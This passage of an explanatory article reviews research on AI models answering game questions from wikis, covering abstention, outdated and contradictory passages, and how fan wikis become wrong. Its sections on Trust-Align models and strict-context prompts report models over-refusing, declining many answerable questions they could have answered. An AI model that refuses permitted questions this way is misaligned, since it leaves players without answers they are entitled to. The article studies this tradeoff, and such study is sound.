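Larger models were more accurate with the wiki, but not better at abstaining. Among the 20 open models, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The correlation between size and correct abstention was −0.24, which could easily be chance. Release date had no clear relationship with abstention either.

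Whether newer models score higher depends on how premise denials are counted. The Qwen3.5 models abstained on an average of 35.1% of the unanswerable questions, and Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7%. Qwen3.5 denied the premise of most of the remaining questions. If denials also count as abstentions, the rates rise to 73.9% and 72.0%, and newer models score higher.

Thakur and colleagues have good reason not to count denials that something exists, because everything in the 300 questions does exist and each denial would mislead a player. But the benchmark has no questions about things that don't exist, such as loaded dice in *Pokémon Sword and Shield*, so a model could do well on it by never denying that something exists.

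Thinking had a similar effect. Without retrieval, it lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points across the 13 models that could run with or without it. Of the abstentions that disappeared, 54.6% became premise denials and the rest became attempted answers. If denials count as abstentions, the average drop disappears. Longer thinking often seems to have led models to say that the thing in question didn't exist instead of saying they didn't know.

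Without retrieval, thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on answerable questions from 23.8% to 38.5% but cut its correct abstention from 45.0% to 6.7%. The tradeoff was much better with the wiki, where thinking raised accuracy from 56.8% to 69.7% and lowered abstention from 87.7% to 73.7%.

With retrieval, thinking made little difference to abstention on average, because it raised abstention by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points in the other seven. A developer would have to test a particular model to know whether to turn thinking on.

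### Training models to abstain

If models guess too often, an obvious remedy is to train them not to. The researchers tested three small models that other groups had trained for this, including two called Trust-Align. Their training had taught the Trust-Align models to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. The table compares them with the ordinary models they came from, all with one round of retrieval:

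| Model | Correct abstention (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7 | 49.1 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0 | 57.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 24.5 |

The Trust-Align models abstained more often, including on answerable questions. The 3B version declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The model it came from had scored 43.2% on those 395, so many of the refusals replaced an answer that would have been at least partly right. When Trust-Align 3B did answer, it was about as accurate as before, at 52.2% compared with 50.3%.

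The test differed somewhat from the Trust-Align models' training because it also let models answer from memory. But missing chunks can't explain most of the refusals. The search failed to return the right chunk for only 63 answerable questions, so Trust-Align 3B must have refused at least 332 with the right chunk in its prompt. The training seems to have made it more reluctant to answer in general, without making it much better at detecting when the prompt contained the answer.

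The third model, Abstain-R1 3B, had learned to say what information was missing. It abstained correctly on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Most of its improvement over the ordinary Qwen2.5 3B came from its prompt, which alone raised the ordinary model's correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%.

Strict instructions can cause the same overcaution in models without special training. In a separate test with one chunk per question, Thakur and colleagues told six open models to answer only from that chunk. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the usual prompt, which allows answers from memory, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. The single chunk was the right one only 46% of the time, so a model that followed the strict instruction had to decline many answerable questions,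 even if it could have answered them from memory. An "only use the wiki" rule therefore has the same effect when the search is poor.

### How reliable the scores are

Models wrote the questions, checked them and graded the answers, so three final-year computing students labelled a sample. The judging model agreed with the students' majority label on 96% of 70 responses to unanswerable questions. Most disagreements were over responses that first said the context lacked the answer and then denied that the thing asked about existed.

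Accuracy was harder to judge. The students scored 30 answers and agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed better with the average of the three judging models, at 0.66. Those models differed in strictness, with average scores up to 12.1 points apart. The 68.5% is therefore only a rough measure of how often the answers were right. The 44-point gain from retrieval is much more reliable, because the same judges graded both conditions and the gain is far larger than their disagreements.

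Thakur and colleagues list other limits of their study. They used one wiki, and other wikis may have more errors or fewer updates. They tested only one way of splitting the pages into chunks and one embedding model. Cost also restricted which models they could run.

### Three games that keep changing

*ChronoPlay* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that follows games as they change. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese games and internet company Tencent, presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The benchmark covers *Dying Light 2*, a zombie game with years of updates; *Dune: Awakening*, an online game that had just launched; and *PUBG Mobile*, a shooter with regular seasons.

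For each game, the researchers collected wiki pages and official patch notes. They also used a model to turn questions from more than 108,000 posts in player communities into templates, with blanks for the names of items or places. GPT-4o then wrote 6,400 questions from the templates and the collected pages. Because the templates came from players' posts, these questions resemble what players ask more closely than the Minecraft questions do. Three experienced players checked a sample of 210 questions and judged 92% to 97% of the answers correct, depending on the game.

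The researchers divided each game's history into phases by what players were discussing and tested four search methods in each phase. They measured *recall*, here the share of the passages behind a question that appear in the top three results. The best method's recall ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, depending on the game and phase.

This recall of 0.34 is not directly comparable with the 91.0% for Minecraft. Thakur and colleagues checked whether one particular chunk was in the top five, whereas a question in *ChronoPlay* can have several source passages. The scores for *PUBG Mobile* imply that each question had three, so the search found about one of them. In the same phase, the top result was one of the three for 49% of the questions. That is still poor for an assistant, though better than it looks from the recall alone.

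Retrieval performance also depends on what players ask. In the fourth phase of *Dying Light 2*, the best method's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.42, just after the share of questions about how the game works rose from 18% to 31%. Answers to these questions are harder to retrieve than answers about system requirements, for example. A score from a game's first month may therefore not hold a year later, even if the retrieval method and the wiki remain equally good.

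BGE-M3, an embedding search that did reasonably well on the other two games, nearly failed on *Dune: Awakening*, with a recall of 0.03 to 0.07, compared with 0.27 to 0.38 for the other three methods. He et al. suggest that it couldn't handle the game's many proper nouns, such as "terrarium of muad'dib". A fault in how the researchers set up the search could explain the result at least as well, because BGE-M3 never put a correct passage first in any phase, and difficulty with names would normally leave a few successes among 3,000 questions.

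When a developer publishes an update, the benchmark adds the patch notes to the collection but keeps the old wiki pages. It replaces the affected questions, so the new ones should have current answers. However, a search can still return the old page, with or without the patch notes.

The six models that wrote answers could also be faithful to a passage and still be wrong, and such an answer would look well sourced to a player. On questions about crashes and errors in *PUBG Mobile*, GPT-4o scored 0.92 out of 1 for sticking to its passages but 0.09 for correctness. The search found almost none of the right passages for those questions. He et al. think it returned pages on similar problems, which GPT-4o then summarised accurately.

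The judge was strict, so the correctness scores are probably too low overall. Three experts reviewed 150 answers. The agreement rates that He and colleagues report imply that the experts passed 123 (82%), while the judge passed 81 (54%).

The 2025 version of *ChronoPlay*, including its appendices, reports no test without retrieval. It can therefore compare searches, phases and models, but it can't show whether the wikis reduced errors or by how much.

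### Real questions from players

Chen and colleagues at NetEase tested DeepSeek-R1 with and without retrieval on 300 questions that players had asked inside a game. Human graders scored the truthfulness of the answers from 0 to 2. The average was 0.147 with careful prompting alone and 0.917 with retrieval. Because the questions came from players, nobody had chosen them for having answers that a search could find.

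The improvement is large, but 0.917 is still less than half the maximum, which suggests that real questions are much harder than the Minecraft results imply. The Minecraft results use a different scale, though, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many people graded each answer or how well the graders agreed. The retrieved text also came from the company's own knowledge base, so the result is only indirect evidence about wikis written by players.

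NetEase's full assistant, which adds web search, a database of linked facts and a hallucination check, scored slightly lower for truthfulness, at 0.875, but higher for usefulness, at 1.688 out of 3 compared with 1.310. The test had only 300 questions, so the small drop in truthfulness may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the additions made the answers more accurate.

### Using a wiki to plan

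Some researchers have given reference text to models that play games. An early example is PokéLLMon, which fights Pokémon battles. According to *A Survey on Game Playing Agents and Large Models* (2024), its developers tried to reduce hallucinations by letting the model learn from feedback during play while also supplying outside knowledge. That knowledge matters in Pokémon because an attack's strength depends on the types of both creatures, so a model that misremembers one pairing can choose a useless move.

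Leung, Wang and Shen (2025), in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, tested whether a wiki could help a model make things in Minecraft. Many such tasks take several steps. A wooden pickaxe needs three planks and two sticks, the sticks need two more planks, and the crafting table needs four. That makes nine planks, which takes three logs at four planks each. A search for "wooden pickaxe" may return only the pickaxe's own recipe.

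The researchers used 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files from the game. They needed the files because the wiki shows recipes as images, which a text copy leaves out. A model turned the material into a graph of 703 goals, each linked to the goals that must come first. To make a pickaxe, the program follows the links down to chopping wood and adds up the materials.

They compared this with GraphRAG, a method that breaks text into facts about things and how they are related. It turned the same pages and files into a graph of 12,388 things. A third system used only the recipes. With Llama 3.2 Vision as the planner and 30 attempts at each task, the success rates, in percent, were:

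| Tasks | No retrieval | GraphRAG | Recipes only | Goal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 83.7 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Stone | 57.4 | 37.8 | 46.7 | 80.0 |
| Iron | 19.8 | 19.4 | 54.4 | 74.0 |
| Gold | 7.5 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 72.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.1 |

GraphRAG had the same source text as the goal graph but did worse than no retrieval on stone tasks. Leung and colleagues found that it returned too many loosely related facts. Stone, for instance, is an ingredient in many tools, and the model received facts about all of them when it only needed those about an axe. The model had trouble picking out the right information, even though the collection contained it.

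The list of materials seems to account for much of the improvement. In a separate test of the plans alone, at most 32% of the plans Llama made without the list could have succeeded, compared with at least 95% of those it made with the list. This test favours the list because the researchers judged the plans against the same graph that had produced it, but the success rates in the game don't have that bias.

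These figures are task completion rates. They don't measure how often a chat model would answer a question wrongly, because an agent can fail by falling into lava or not finding a diamond. They are most relevant to questions like "what do I need for a diamond pickaxe?", which require combining information from several pages.

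## Controlled experiments with outdated, contradictory and irrelevant passages

In the game-wiki experiments, a search chose the passages, so a wrong answer could follow from several kinds of bad text at once. Other researchers choose the passages themselves. They give a model text with a known fault and measure how it responds. Four faults matter for a game wiki:

- The passage is about a related subject but lacks the answer, like a page on iron horse armour when the player asks about copper.
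- The passage was true until an update superseded it, like the old recipe for copper trapdoors.
- Two passages disagree, as two commercial guides did about copper horse armour.
- The passage is false and always was, because of a mistake or a joke.

A good assistant would abstain in the first case, use newer information in the second, resolve or report the disagreement in the third, and disregard the page in the fourth. Outdated information is hard to recognise because an old armour value looks exactly like a current one.

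### Related passages that lack the answer

Thakur and colleagues retrieved outdated passages by searching a wiki copy that lacked later additions to Minecraft. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this fault more generally. Passages are *sufficient* for a question if they contain enough information for a plausible answer, and insufficient if the information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

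*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient passages with a question about which laboratory had the Room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient, while one about the causes of 404 errors is relevant but insufficient.

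The Room 404 story is a popular myth, but the passage is still labeled sufficient because the label doesn't require it to be true. Joren and colleagues chose this definition partly because an assistant doesn't have the right answer in advance and can only check whether the passages offer one. This check can catch missing answers and some contradictions, but an outdated or false page will pass.

People labelled 115 sets of passages by this definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with 93% of their labels. The researchers then had five models answer the questions, with these results in percent:

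| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

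Only 52 of the questions had insufficient passages, so each response changes a model's score by about 2 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. But every model answered at least 15% of those questions incorrectly, and three answered more than a third incorrectly. All five models date from 2024, and their successors may abstain more reliably.

On three larger sets of questions, the leading models answered correctly in roughly 35% to 62% of cases where the passages were insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, so the model could guess. In other cases it could answer from memory, or combine its memory with one missing step from the passages. An assistant that refused to answer whenever its passages were insufficient would lose these correct answers. It would probably lose fewer on questions about armour values, which are hard to guess and which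 models have seldom memorised.

Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The 10.2% appears to cover a whole set of questions, while the 66.1% covers only those for which the search found too little, which are probably harder. The increase therefore may not contradict the Minecraft results, in which passages without the answer made models abstain more often. Thakur and colleagues tested the same questions with and without passages, but their prompts also differed. It is therefore unclear whether irrelevant passages generally make models more willing to guess.

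### Irrelevant text beside the right passage

A search often returns the right passage along with several that only look right. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) tested how these extra passages affect models, using 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage containing the answer and added "distracting" passages, which were the highest-ranked passages that didn't contain the answer.

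Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage. Adding one distracting passage lowered this to 42.8% when the right passage stayed next to the question. With 18 distracting passages and the right one in the middle, accuracy fell to 18.0%.

Surprisingly, passages picked at random from Wikipedia could improve accuracy. Adding 14 of them before the right passage raised Llama 2's accuracy slightly, to 58.6%. In a more realistic test with search results, random text improved accuracy by as much as 35% in relative terms. Cuconasu and colleagues therefore suggested retrieving a few passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random ones.

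That advice has not held up. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) got the same results with the original set-up, which asked for an answer of at most five tokens and cut off every reply at 15. But when they ran a newer model, Llama 3 8B, with the same set-up and only the right passage, it scored 14.6%, largely because 73.6% of its replies contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, instead of an answer. Adding twelve random passages raised the score to 68.7%, apparently by disrupting this pattern.

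With a clearer prompt and room for 100-token answers, Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the right passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random ones added. Random passages didn't meaningfully help three other newer models under that prompt either. The original benefit came mostly from a prompt that had made the models do badly without the random passages.

The same prompt may have exaggerated the harm from distracting passages, which Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced only with the older models and settings. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *HoH*. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly with two distracting passages beside the right one, and 92.6% with six. Related passages therefore seem to harm reasonably capable models mostly when the right passage is missing.

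### Checking for gaps before the model answers

Models often answer questions when the passages are insufficient, even if they are told to abstain. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages. Phi-4, which had the lowest rate, also refused 18.3% of the questions that its passages could answer. The largest model had only 32 billion weights, so these rates may not apply to the leading commercial products.

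The researchers propose having a separate program judge the passages before the model sees them. Their program, RINSE, combines three checks:

1. It splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for each one in the passages. A page on iron horse armour would match most of a question about copper horse armour, but not the word "copper".
2. A small question-answering model looks for a phrase that it rates as a better response than "no answer".
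3. A language model with 1.5 billion weights reads the question and up to five passages together. RINSE compares its activations with a pattern typical of sufficient evidence.

The first check suits missing facts, the second suits on-topic pages that don't contain an answer, and the third suits answers spread across several passages. RINSE adds the three scores with equal weight.

In a test on pairs of examples, one with sufficient evidence and one without, RINSE scored the first higher 83.7% of the time, averaged over six datasets, compared with 50% for chance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4% when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient. But it could answer only yes or no, so it often gave both examples in a pair the same label, which counted as half a point.

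Such tests can easily contain unintended shortcuts. Chen, Hua and Xiao compared complete sets of passages with sets in which a needed passage had been replaced by a related one that lacked the needed fact. A program could identify the complete set in 94.1% of pairs just by counting how many of the question's important words appeared in the passages, without judging whether they answered the question. RINSE scored 77.6% on pairs where both sets had the same count.

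RINSE had a modest practical benefit. Placed in front of the 12 models, it lowered the share of questions they answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the passages were insufficient, but also from 86.1% to 78.3% when they were sufficient. If a needless refusal is as bad as an unsupported answer, the check is worthwhile only when more than about 38% of questions have insufficient passages, or about 24% if an unsupported answer is twice as bad. In the Minecraft test, the search missed the right chunk for only 9% of the questions that the wiki could answer. A check with these error rates would probably do more harm than good on an up-to-date wiki, but it could be useful just after a large update.

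Joren and colleagues tried a less drastic method that combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. The assistant abstains when the combined score falls below a threshold set by the developer. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the combined method raised the share of right answers by up to about 10 percentage points over confidence alone, though it made no difference for Gemma on one dataset.

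Training was less successful. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient passages. On difficult multi-step questions, the model's abstention rate then fell from 11.8% to 2.2%. Training on the other 1,600 examples, which all had answers, seems to have made it answer more often. The Trust-Align models in the Minecraft test had the opposite problem and abstained too often, so the mix of training examples matters a great deal.

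### Passages that an update has superseded

None of these checks can catch a page that answers the question with last year's number. To study such pages, Ouyang and colleagues collected facts that had changed on Wikipedia, starting with copies from 1 June and 1 July 2024 and adding new copies each month:

1. A program compared the two versions of each article and found the sentences that differed.
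2. Simple rules and a small language model removed edits that changed the wording but not the facts. The researchers had trained this model on sentence pairs that people had checked, and it was right 96.8% of the time.
3. Another model wrote a question about each change, with a current answer and an outdated one. The two versions of the sentence became the current and outdated passages.

The method produced 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them in their tests. It closely matches what happens when a wiki editor changes a damage value and someone still has a copy of the old page.

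Each model received three passages, one of which was always current. In one condition the other two were irrelevant, and in the other condition one of them was outdated. The prompt gave today's date and the date of each passage's last change, and told the model to prefer the newest information. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | No outdated passage: right | No outdated passage: wrong | One outdated passage: right | One outdated passage: wrong |
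|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 4.3 | 81.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 4.9 | 66.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2 | 4.1 | 54.5 | 19.9 |

Wrong answers more than tripled for every model, even though the prompt included the correct passage and its date. The models also declined to answer more often, perhaps because they detected the disagreement but couldn't resolve it.

An outdated page can be worse for a player than no page. The models often gave the old answer confidently when the search found only the outdated passage, but they were usually unsure and gave fewer wrong answers when it found neither passage.

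Another test measured whether the models could tell which passage was current. When Llama 3.1 70B judged both passages correctly, it answered 93.2% of the questions correctly. When it misjudged both, it answered only 24.7% correctly. When it recognised the old passage as outdated but didn't recognise the new one as current, 35.9% of its answers were wrong. Models need to recognise current passages as well as outdated ones, because otherwise they have no passage they consider current.

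### An invented example: a bow before and after a patch

The following game, weapon and numbers are invented. Version 1.4 of a game cuts the damage of a weapon called the Ashbow from 40 to 35. The assistant's index holds two passages about it:

- A wiki page, last edited 120 days ago under version 1.3: "The Ashbow deals 40 damage. The guard captain in the north tower drops it."
- A patch note, published 20 days ago with version 1.4: "Ashbow damage reduced from 40 to 35."

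Suppose a player asks, "How much damage does the Ashbow deal?" A plain similarity search ignores dates, and the outdated page's first sentence is worded almost like the question, so the page might score 0.86 and the newer patch note 0.79. If the assistant reads only the top passage, it will answer 40 and link to the page, so the answer will be grounded in a source but wrong. If it reads both, it has to work out that the patch note overrides the page.

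A strict date filter searches only text published since the latest patch. It returns the note, and the answer is 35. But if the player then asks where to find the bow, the filter returns nothing, because the location, which never changed, appears only on the old page.

Date weighting is gentler. Suppose the system halves a passage's score for every 120 days of age. The page now scores 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43, and the patch note scores 0.79 × 0.89, or about 0.70, so the note ranks first. For the question about the location, suppose the page starts with 0.90 and a 20-day-old announcement about a different bow starts with 0.60. Weighting lowers these scores to 0.45 and 0.53, so the page ranks below an announcement that doesn't help answer the question.

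Version labels record which version of the game a passage describes. Filtering for version 1.4 loses the location, just as the strict date filter does. A better rule is to find the latest statement of each fact up to the player's own version. This rule also gives the correct answer, 40, to a player whose console hasn't received the patch.

| Method | Damage, player on 1.4 | Location, player on 1.4 | Damage, player on 1.3 |
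|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | Both, page first | Page | Both, page first |
| Only text since the patch | Patch note | Nothing useful | Patch note (wrong version) |
| Only text labelled with the player's version | Patch note | Nothing useful | Page |
| Latest statement of each fact up to the player's version | Patch note | Page | Page |

The last method gives the best results but takes the most work, because it needs a version number for each fact. A single wiki page can contain a location from version 1.0, a damage value from 1.3 and a price from 1.4.

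*ChronoPlay* tags each passage with the game items it mentions. When a patch note arrives, it uses the tags to find every test question about the affected items. An assistant could use the same tags to mark old wiki passages as doubtful, but it would mark the whole Ashbow page, including the location.

Edit dates can also mislead. Suppose an editor corrects a spelling mistake on the Ashbow page today but overlooks the outdated damage value of 40. The page now looks newer than the patch note, so a date filter would let it through, and a model that prefers the newest passage would choose it.

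### How well dates worked in tests

Ouyang and colleagues tested date weighting on a search engine that held both current and old versions of Wikipedia articles. Without the weighting, the top five results included a current document with the answer for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. With it, those figures fell to 70.2% and 49.5%.

Date weighting therefore removed outdated documents from the results for about 39 questions in 100, but it also removed current ones for about 17. Some of the current documents it removed may have been like the page giving the Ashbow's location, which was correct but hadn't been edited recently. Newer embedding models and a reranker still returned outdated passages for more than half of the questions, and those that were better at finding current passages also found more outdated ones.

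The order of the passages also mattered, but in different ways for different models. These results are for one current, one outdated and one irrelevant passage, in percent:

| Order | Llama 3.1 70B: right | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance | 81.1 | 14.1 | 66.9 | 18.7 | 54.5 | 19.9 |
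| Newest first | 88.4 | 8.9 | 70.2 | 21.1 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Newest last | 73.5 | 19.5 | 62.0 | 21.5 | 63.9 | 11.7 |

Putting the newest passage first made Llama 3.1 70B considerably more accurate and Qwen2.5 much less accurate. Qwen may give more weight to text near the end of the prompt. The prompt always included the dates, so a model that used them properly would have scored about the same in any order. Sorting by date is easy, but a developer would need to retest it after switching models.

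All of these tests included date labels, so they measure how many errors remain with labels but not how many the labels prevented. They also don't show whether version labels would work better, since Wikipedia articles have nothing equivalent to a game's version number. The old and new passages were nearly identical sentences from the same article, and a patch note that gives both the old number and the new one may be easier for a model to interpret.

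If an assistant searches a copy of one wiki, the simplest remedy is to replace each page in the copy when editors change the original. This prevents the conflict in Ouyang and colleagues' tests, but only for pages the editors have updated.

### Contradictory and false passages

In the *FaithEval* benchmark, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) gave models passages that lacked the answer, contradicted one another or stated something false. The false passages explain the paper's subtitle, which asks whether a model can stay faithful to its context even if "The Moon is Made of Marshmallows".

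*Thomson* (2026), which uses part of the benchmark to test models for legal work, lists 2,400 questions with missing answers and 1,500 with contradictions. One question with a missing answer asks whether solo drivers or carpoolers were the larger group in 2009, but the passage gives figures for solo drivers in 2009 and for carpoolers only in 2015. In one of the questions with contradictions, two documents give different names for the same character.

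According to *aiXamine* (2025), the model should reply "unknown" when the answer is missing and "conflict" when the passages disagree. When the passage is false, the model should still follow it. False passages were particularly difficult for models, which often gave the commonly accepted answer instead of the passage's, according to the summary in *HalluLens* (2025). Larger models were not necessarily more faithful to their passages than smaller ones.

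Reporting a conflict isn't always the best reply. If a model receives the old Ashbow page and the patch note, *FaithEval*'s rule for contradictions would favour reporting that the sources disagree, while Ouyang and colleagues would expect 35. Answering 35 is more useful, because the note explains why the page has a different number. If one undated guide gives a piece of armour 5 points and another gives it 2, with no explanation for the difference, an assistant should report both values or look for a better source.

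A high score on the false passages also has a drawback. Suppose a model learned from its training text that the Ashbow deals 40 damage. In one conversation it receives a patch note that changes the figure to 35, and in another it receives a page that someone has edited to 400 as a joke. A model that always follows the page will answer 35 and then the false 400, while one that always answers from memory will say 40 both times and miss the correction. No fixed preference for pages or memory can therefore be right in both cases.

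*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) addresses the related case in which the passages lack the answer. It defines a faithful model as one that answers when the passages contain the key information and abstains when that information is removed. By this strict standard, a model that then answers correctly from memory has still failed. The standard makes sense for a developer who wants every claim to have a source, but a player who only wants the right number would not call that answer a failure.

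Whether to prefer the retrieved passage or the model's memory depends on which is more often right. On PopQA, retrieved paragraphs corrected GPT-3 more often than they misled it, especially on rarely viewed subjects. For an obscure item, or anything added after the model's knowledge cut-off, the wiki is usually the better choice even if it contains some errors. For a famous fact that has never changed, a surprising value on one page is more likely to be a mistake.

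*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) uses the term "situated faithfulness" for trusting outside text as much as the situation warrants. The methods it compares include rules based on the model's confidence. Such rules could protect against the joker's 400, but they could fail after a patch, because a model may be most confident about the old values that players repeated online for years.

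## How wikis become wrong or outdated, and cases where assistants repeated them

To decide whether an assistant should rely on a wiki page or its training, a developer needs to know how often wiki pages are wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this for a game wiki, but researchers have measured one kind of error on Wikipedia, and the ordinary causes of errors are easy to describe.

### Ordinary causes of error

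Wiki pages become outdated whenever a game changes. After a patch alters a recipe, an editor has to notice, correct the item's page and find every other page that gives the recipe, such as those for its ingredients. If the editor misses one, the wiki contains both the old and new recipes, and a search may return either.

Some outdated pages stay up for years. The largest wiki about the *Legend of Zelda* games left Fandom on 19 October 2022, according to Bulbapedia's *Zelda Wiki*. In March 2026, a page on another Fandom site, Nintendo Wiki's *Zelda Wiki*, still said that the Zelda wiki's membership of an alliance of independent wikis was "currently in dispute due to its acquisition by Fandom". The word "currently" makes the sentence look up to date.

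A small game's wiki may have almost nobody to update it. Volunteers mostly write about what they play, so the wiki might have a page for every character but nothing about the controls. A person browsing the site would soon notice the gap, but a search program returns the closest text it can find, even if that text is about something else.

Anyone can edit most wikis, so anyone can blank a page or change a number as a joke. If an editor undoes the change an hour later, a copy that a developer refreshes every 30 days has a 1 in 720 chance of including it. But if the copy does include it, the assistant can repeat the joke for a month.

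The company that hosts a wiki can also overrule its editors. In 2023, Fandom replaced the McDonald's Wiki page on Grimace, a mascot of the chain, with a milkshake advertisement, as Nakash (2024) describes in *What a community-led shift to independent fan wikis means for game developers*. One contributor saw no point in restoring the text if Fandom was paying someone to remove it.

### Duplicate wikis

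When a wiki's community moves to a new host, the old copy usually stays online, as happened with Minecraft's wiki. The Zelda wiki was independent until 2017, when it moved to Gamepedia, a host that Fandom bought a year later, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Zelda wiki splits from Fandom in move to regain independence*. In 2022 its editors left Fandom, blaming the company's "recent buyouts and questionable staffing decisions", and urged other wikis to follow. Fandom did not comment. Four days after the announcement, the original was still available on Fandom, according to *Largest Zelda Wiki On the Internet Has Gone Independent* (Black, 2022).

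Fandom once ran a separate Zelda wiki called Zeldapedia, whose users agreed in 2019 to merge into the Zelda Wiki. When the Zelda Wiki left Fandom, it used the name Zeldapedia for about three months, then returned to its old name and changed its address again. A developer who put "Zeldapedia" on a list of trusted sources could have meant either site, depending on the year.

When a wiki leaves Fandom, search engines can rank the old copy above the new one. Lee, whose company hosts wikis that have left Fandom, estimates that 85% of a wiki's visits come from Google. Years of links point to the old address, and he writes that Google keeps ranking the old copy first as its pages become outdated. The RuneScape Wiki recovered 95% of its visits within a year of leaving, but only after what he calls a large, sustained effort. In the meantime, an assistant that relies on web search could easily read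 the abandoned copy.

One copy of a wiki can cover a whole game that the other lacks. When the editors of the *Hollow Knight* wiki left Fandom on 31 October 2023, they announced in *Moving from Fandom* (Hollow Knight Wiki, 2023) that they would not add anything about the sequel, *Silksong*, to the old site, so any pages about it there would have to come from other people.

The wiki for *Grand Theft Auto* shows another way a duplicate can mislead. Its editors left Fandom in March 2026 after a nearly unanimous vote, Kotaku (2026) reported. The old copy kept almost 23,000 articles but lost all its active contributors, and it became outdated. After an update to *Grand Theft Auto Online* came out in July, text from the new wiki's articles about it began to appear on the old one, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Fandom/GTA Wiki Plagiarism Scandal* (2026). GameLuster's *A Copied Typo Is the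 Smoking Gun in GTA Wiki’s Fandom Plagiarism Row* reports that the copied text included a typo.

Fandom first rejected a copyright complaint, arguing that two wikis with a shared history would naturally overlap when they covered the same update. After press coverage, Fandom reviewed the matter again, removed the text and ended its relationship with the contributor.

The copying at least brought part of the old site up to date for readers, but it could mislead an assistant that treats agreement between two sites as confirmation. If the new wiki had made a factual mistake about the update, both sites would have contained it, and the assistant would have taken one mistake for two independent reports.

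### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) looks for facts in English Wikipedia that conflict with other content there. For example, one article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table on another page dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

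The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a copy of Wikipedia made on 1 November 2024. Their program, CLAIRE, used a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for evidence against each one. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these were contradicted, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers call 3.3% a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed some, although the interval allows for a lower figure.

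The percentage is not an error rate, because when two statements conflict, both count as contradicted even though one may be right. A false statement that no other page disputes isn't counted. Many armour values and drop rates on a game wiki could be wrong in that way.

To see what the conflicts were about, the researchers collected 331 from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. Of these, 54.7% involved numbers, and 42% of the numerical conflicts were off by one, often in a date. Numbers also make up much of a game wiki. The paper also gives rates by subject, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%, so they are at best a guide to which subjects are worse.

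The conflicts also affect tests of language models. The researchers found that Wikipedia contradicted 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia. A model that gave the other answer would be marked wrong even if that answer was correct.

Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, a program that helps detect them, than with their usual tools. Without human help, the best system ranked a contradicted fact above a consistent one only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A game wiki could use such a program to suggest pages for editors to check, but not to correct them.

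No similar audit of any game wiki appears to exist. One would be fairly easy for a game whose developer shares its data, because a program could compare every number on the wiki with the game's files.

### Fiction that looks like fact

Some wikis contain invented information on purpose. In September 2024, Google showed people who searched for the release date of *Bugsnax 2* that "Bugsnax 2 the City" was coming on 15 October. The developer, Young Horses, was not making a sequel. PC Gamer found that the date came from Idea Wiki, where fans write about games and films they would like to exist.

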